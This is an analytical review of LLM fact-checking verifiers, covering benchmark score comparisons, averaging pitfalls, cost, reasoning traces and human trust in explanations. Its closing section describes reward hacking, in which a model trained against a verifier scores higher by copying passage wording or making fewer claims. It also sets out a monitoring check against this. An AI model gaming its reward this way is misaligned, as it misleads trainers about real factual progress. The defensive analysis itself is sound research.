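ClaimDecomp and PubHealth account for 3.6 points of DecomposeRL's 5.8-point lead on the nine datasets. On ClaimDecomp, the untrained Qwen model beats MiniCheck by 17 points without writing any reasoning, so most of DecomposeRL's lead on that dataset does not come from learning to reason.

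Comparing DecomposeRL with the untrained model is more informative because both use the same base model. The largest gains are on HoVer (5.4 points) and Ex-FEVER (4.9), whose claims require several hops. Accuracy fell slightly on FEVEROUS. MiniCheck does best on LLM-AggreFact and on WiCE, which is one of LLM-AggreFact's sources. There is therefore good reason to choose MiniCheck for checking summaries and retrieved answers, and some reason to choose DecomposeRL for multi-hop claims.

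### Why scores from different papers don't form a ranking

*DecomposeRL* reports a score of 80.3% for MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, but Rao and colleagues and Ye and colleagues report 77.4% for the same model on nominally the same benchmark. Comparing that 77.4% with DecomposeRL's own 77.0% would make the two verifiers look almost equal, although MiniCheck scored 3.3 points higher when both were tested under the same conditions. ThinknCheck's 78.1% would likewise seem to beat DecomposeRL's 77.0%, but the two papers measured performance differently.

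One possible cause is the method of averaging. The 77.4% is the plain mean of 11 balanced accuracies, one per dataset. A tester could instead pool all the claims and calculate balanced accuracy once, which can give a very different result. Suppose one dataset has 900 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones, and another has the reverse. A verifier that has learned to recognise the dataset, without checking any claims, could accept everything in the first and reject everything in the second. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% on each dataset but 90% on the pooled claims, because it gets 900 of the 1,000 supported claims and 900 of the 1,000 unsupported ones right.

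SciFact is a starker case. Rao and colleagues report a doubtful 50.0% for MiniCheck there. Seo and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 89.8 on 89 cleaned SciFact claims, and MiniCheck scored almost as high before they corrected the labels. Neither the choice of measure nor the small sample plausibly explains so large a gap. A sound comparison might well reverse ThinknCheck's lead on SciFact.

Scores differ even between papers that use the same cleaned data. Seo and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o without examples average 83.3 over the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer. Si and colleagues took their test data from that collection and got 76.1. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but they can't explain why MiniCheck, which takes no instructions, also dropped from 86.7 to about 81 on the LLM-AggreFact part. The averaging method accounts for only about one point of that drop. The two groups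 probably used different versions of the data or different scoring code.

### Comparing small verifiers with frontier models

The newest frontier model in these comparisons is GPT-5.2, which stronger models have since replaced. In Si and colleagues' tests, its average macro-F1 was 0.3 points below FaithLens's. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 datasets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on HoVer. FaithLens's higher average comes mainly from two summarisation datasets, where it led by six or seven points.

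A difference of 0.3 points is too small to rank them. If a verifier is right on a share *a* of *n* supported claims and a share *b* of *m* unsupported ones, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

½ √( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m ).

The cleaned collection has 717 supported and 547 unsupported claims in these 12 datasets. At 86% accuracy on both labels, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.9 points. The uncertainty is much greater for individual datasets. One set of news summaries contains only 21 unsupported claims, so each one changes the accuracy on that label by almost five points.

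When two models judge the same claims, a paired bootstrap is more sensitive than comparing each model's separate interval. The tester draws a new set of claims at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the models' scores on it. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Measuring how much scores vary by chance in training requires several training runs with different random seeds.

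The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Seo and colleagues wrote nine worked examples, three for each of three labels, and put them in the prompts of 12 general models. The examples raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 83.3 to 87.3 and o1's from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in their study. With four other sets of examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4, so the gain did not depend on a lucky selection. A claim that a small verifier beats a frontier model is much stronger if the frontier model's prompt included examples.

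### Does written reasoning earn its cost?

Si and colleagues measured the cost of checking about 1,200 claims. Converted to 1,000 claims, their figures are:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 76.8 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 84.4 | $1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $9.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $12.75 |
| o1 | 76.8 | $117 |

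The cost per claim for FaithLens is based on renting a processor at $0.80 an hour, and would be higher if the processor sat idle for much of the day. Prices for the other models soon go out of date, but this affects the comparison between the two DeepSeek rows less. Turning on extended reasoning raised DeepSeek's macro-F1 by 7.6 points and its cost by half, which is good value for most uses.

Extended reasoning was much poorer value in Ye and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models. They gave their four criteria to two versions of each model, one that follows the criteria directly and one that first thinks at length. They also tried simply asking the direct version for a judgement of the whole claim. These are the results on LLM-AggreFact:

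| Method | 4B: balanced accuracy | 4B: tokens | 30B: balanced accuracy | 30B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.1% | – | 74.7% | – |
| Split claim, four criteria | 75.6% | 2,133 | 76.3% | 1,024 |
| The same, with extended thinking | 73.1% | 17,025 | 74.5% | 5,782 |

The guided version was more accurate than the thinking version and used 82% to 87% fewer tokens. On FacTax-Benchmark, it used about 90% fewer. Both versions had the criteria, so the experiment measures the effect of adding long, open-ended thinking to a guided prompt. The paper's abstract suggests that it compares guided with unguided reasoning, which it doesn't. The large model with extended thinking did no better than the one answering a plain question.

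ClearCheck, an eight-billion-parameter verifier trained by Seo and colleagues, provides the most direct test of whether a verifier needs to write its reasoning. For each training claim, it learned from two outputs, one with only a verdict and one with a reasoning trace before the verdict, so a user can request either form. Macro-F1 was 83.8 both with and without the trace. A version trained only on bare verdicts scored 80.9.

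Training on traces seems to have helped by about three points, but writing them at test time added nothing, even for claims that take several steps to check. ClearCheck scored 67.9 with traces and 69.0 without on CoverBench, and 84.3 and 83.9 on HoVer. These scores come from single training runs, and equal scores don't prove that the model gives the same verdict on each claim with and without a trace. Still, the result casts doubt on whether ClearCheck's accuracy depends on writing out its steps. It also suggests that users could save compute by requesting only verdicts for most claims, and a trace only when somebody will read it. That trace would come from a separate run, so it couldn't explain how the model reached the first verdict.

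Splitting claims in advance may also add work without improving results much. When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 decompose the claims first, the scores of ten verifiers changed by no more than half a point. FaithLens rose from 86.4 to 86.6, and GPT-5.2 fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Most claims in this collection are single sentences, so splitting might help more with longer answers.

### Trace length and accuracy

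Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's outputs on LLM-AggreFact by trace length, divided them into ten equal groups, and calculated balanced accuracy for each. Accuracy was highest for traces of medium length and fell as traces got shorter or longer.

The errors at the two ends differ. Recall exceeds precision for short traces and falls below it for long ones, with "supported" as the label being measured. The ratio between them has a simple meaning:

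recall / precision = (claims accepted) / (claims actually supported).

If 100 claims are supported and the verifier accepts 120, of which 90 are correct, recall is 90%, precision is 75%, and the ratio of accepted to supported claims is 1.2. ThinknCheck accepts too many claims after short reasoning traces and too few after long ones. Many of the claims it wrongly accepts reuse the passage's words. After long traces, it tends to be overcautious or fail to combine all the evidence.

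Harder claims need more evidence and produce longer traces, so the drop in accuracy for long traces may reflect the difficulty of the claims, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Limiting every trace to a middling length therefore might not raise accuracy. A better test would be to generate many traces for each claim and compare the long ones with the short ones. For now, length is more useful as a warning sign, and a newsroom could have a person check claims with unusually short or long traces first.

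### Errors by domain

ThinknCheck's typical mistakes depend on the kind of claim. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common errors are relying on shared words (5.3%) and failing to combine evidence (4.6%). These figures are probably shares of all claims, because as shares of errors they would leave about 90% of the errors unexplained. On SciFact, 41.4% of the errors come from excessive caution and 32.8% involve negation or time. On the school mathematics claims in GSMClaims, 43.2% of the errors involve arithmetic and 0.9% involve negation or time.

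A single accuracy figure would hide these differences, and the errors need different fixes. A calculator might help with GSMClaims but would not stop a verifier from rejecting well-supported scientific claims.

Large models make other mistakes. Of the 68 errors that Seo and colleagues confirmed by hand, 47% came from overlooking a detail of the claim, 37% from misreading the evidence, and only 7% from numerical mistakes. The reasoning behind these errors had passed a judge model's check, so a reader could easily miss them too.

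### Verdicts that are too strict

Careful reasoning can make a verifier reject claims that most readers would accept. Ye and colleagues looked at their method's wrong verdicts and found that the model was sometimes too strict, mostly when checking the relation between subject and object or deciding what the passage implies. In one case, the model correctly judged that the passage supported the claim, but then rejected the claim because of a small difference in wording.

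Chungkham's (2025) thesis, *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, uses QuanTemp, a set of real-world claims involving numbers, labelled true, false or conflicting. Splitting claims into sub-questions helped with the conflicting ones, which are partly right and partly wrong, but could lower accuracy on true ones. Chungkham calls this problem "overthinking" and traces it to noisy evidence and sub-questions that are too specific. Chungkham therefore trained a model to decide which claims to split.

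A second remedy was to generate ten outputs per claim and have a small reward model choose the best. This raised macro-F1 by 18.8% relative to the baseline and made the verdicts more lenient, but each check takes at least ten times as much computation. More lenient verdicts are an improvement only if the labels follow a lenient standard. Fact-checkers may rate a claim with a rounded figure as true, whereas someone checking a financial summary against its source may want the same claim rejected.

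Large models can also err in the opposite direction. On the 159 ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues set aside, o1 answered "supported" for about 86% when given no examples and about 60% when given nine. Neither figure is better, because these claims have no reliable right answer, but the difference shows that a few examples can change a model's strictness considerably. It is therefore worth choosing examples that reflect the intended use.

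### Scores, thresholds and fixed verdicts

The user of a verdict-only classifier such as MiniCheck can choose how strict it should be by moving the threshold on its score. Suppose the score is a well-calibrated probability *p* that the passage supports the claim, so that 90% of claims with a score of 0.9 are supported. If accepting an unsupported claim costs *A* and rejecting a supported one costs *R*, accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pR, which means

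p > A / (A + R).

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful, and 0.9 if publishing an unsupported claim is nine times as harmful as needlessly rechecking a supported one.

A threshold gives less control over a reasoning verifier. By the end of a trace, one verdict usually has nearly all the probability, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave most verdicts unchanged. DecomposeRL's wrong verdict about the golfers, for example, had a confidence of 0.998. A user could generate several traces and use the share that end in "supported" as a score, but this would take several times the compute. But Ye and colleagues point out that a fixed verdict needs no threshold tuned to each dataset, which helps users without labelled claims from a new source.

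The share of unsupported claims matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones, and 50 of the 1,000 sentences it checks are unsupported. It catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 190 supported sentences, so only about one flag in six is correct. A system that automatically deletes flagged sentences would mostly delete supported ones. If people review only the flagged sentences, they read 230 instead of 1,000 but miss ten unsupported ones.

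### Do explanations help people judge a verdict?

People who review verdicts need to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines an explanation's utility as how much it helps with a goal like this, and distinguishes utility from plausibility and faithfulness. A persuasive explanation has no utility for this goal if it increases acceptance of right and wrong verdicts equally.

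Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people who were not professional fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims with a model's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that they could open with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third only a restatement of the verdict and the score. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research:

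| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the study gives no good evidence that either explanation helped or harmed people's choices. The explanations did change what people read, as participants without one were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups). People said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

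These explanations justified a verdict the model had already given, and the researchers had edited them for length and consistency. A raw reasoning trace might have a different effect. Good access to the evidence probably mattered too. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, few people clicked the links, whereas here 64% opened both documents for every claim.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did test raw traces, but on problems that participants could not check for themselves. They showed high-school graduates difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each. The share of wrong answers accepted follows from the paper's other figures:

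| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, and it led to the same share of correct judgements as seeing two-sided arguments. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve judgement. Two-sided arguments were better for catching wrong answers and traces for recognising right ones, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of six points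 could easily be chance.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reviews several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right, and notes that measures to reduce this overreliance have generally failed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a PDF. Both retrieved passages and written explanations made them faster than the PDF alone, but the explanations made them worse at detecting wrong answers. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may give higher accuracy on complex ones.

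This favours a verifier interface that opens the cited sentences beside the trace. A newsroom can test its interface by showing some staff the verdict and evidence, and others the trace as well, then comparing how often each group accepts right and wrong verdicts. Asking staff whether the trace helps is a poor substitute, because participants in Warren and colleagues' study rated explanations as more helpful than no explanation but were no more selective about which verdicts they relied on.

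### Verifiers that train other models

When a verifier scores text for training, nobody reads most of its traces, and cost matters more. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt and 30 claims per answer. At the prices above, those 24 million checks would cost about $2,000 with FaithLens and $306,000 with GPT-5.2.

Seo and colleagues describe several ways to use a verifier's results. FactTune uses a verifier based on a small Llama model to decide which of two responses is more factual, then applies DPO to the pair. Mask-DPO scores individual sentences, so one false statement doesn't count against an otherwise accurate answer. Another system uses the verifier's written reasoning to correct a faulty response and trains on the corrected and original versions. That reasoning is directly useful even if it doesn't reflect how the verifier reached its verdict, because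 a sound criticism still helps correct the response.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how well it will work as a source of reward, because training changes the text it has to judge. Suppose a model makes two kinds of unsupported statement, and the verifier catches 95% of the obvious ones but only 50% of those that reuse the passage's words. If 90% are obvious at first, the verifier catches 90.5% overall. Training makes the obvious ones rare because they lose reward. Once 90% reuse the passage's words, the same verifier catches only 54.5%. ThinknCheck tends to accept unsupported claims of this second kind, so it would be a risky choice for providing the reward.

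If a verifier is too strict, a model can raise its score by copying sentences from the passage or making fewer claims, and either may be mistaken for progress in factuality. *DecomposeRL* lists a related limitation, which is that a model may take on the blind spots of the judge that rewards it.

During such a run, the trainers should therefore have people label samples of the model's latest output and score the same samples with a second verifier that is not used for reward. If the first verifier's scores keep rising while the human labels and the second verifier's scores do not improve, the model has probably begun to exploit the first verifier's errors.
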